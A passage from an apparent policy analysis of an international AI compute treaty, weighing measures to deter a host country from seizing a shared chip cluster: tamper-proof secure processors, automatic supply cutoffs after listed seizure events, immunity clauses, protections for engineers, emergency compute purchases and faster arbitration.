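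Scher and Thiergart also discuss a secure processor attached to each chip, in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years. If Anyone Builds It cites a more cautious estimate of two to five years for the best security measures on chips, and reports no known significant progress towards them. An agreement that had to start sooner could at least keep trained models and encryption keys outside the host country.

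A response that members have agreed in advance would add almost as much, especially if it applies unless they vote to stop it. The treaty could list events that count as a seizure: expelling inspectors, disabling cameras, replacing the operator without consent, or refusing to let the chips leave. Within 48 hours of any of these, the members that make chips, parts and software would have to stop supplying the host. This would make a response faster and more likely. It would also avoid the requirement in the draft by Scher and colleagues that both the United States and China agree before the council acts. Governments might still fail to keep their promise, but the host could no longer count on a veto to block the response.

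Immunity supports such a list by removing the innocent explanations a host could give for its actions. For that purpose, an international body should own the chips, and the immunity clause should cover orders to the operator as well as orders against the property. A broad security exception like the ones in CERN's agreements would undo much of the benefit. Emergency entry is unavoidable, but the treaty could require the host to let inspectors back in within hours.

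Protecting the engineers could matter more at a chip cluster than at a uranium store. Running a large cluster takes scarce skills, so a host is less likely to get seized machines working if the engineers can refuse its orders and leave the country, which lowers *s* in the formula. The host could still use its own engineers if it had trained enough of them.

A host with ordinary computing needs would be less tempted to seize the chips if it could lawfully buy extra computing time in an emergency, much as Kazakhstan is less tempted to seize the IAEA's uranium because it has the right to apply for it. This option would not deter a host that wanted the chips for a training run the treaty forbids.

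Faster arbitration would probably add the least deterrence. Even if a tribunal could issue an order within a week telling a host to stop a seizure, it would still depend on other governments to enforce the order, though its ruling might help them justify sanctions to their own parliaments and companies.
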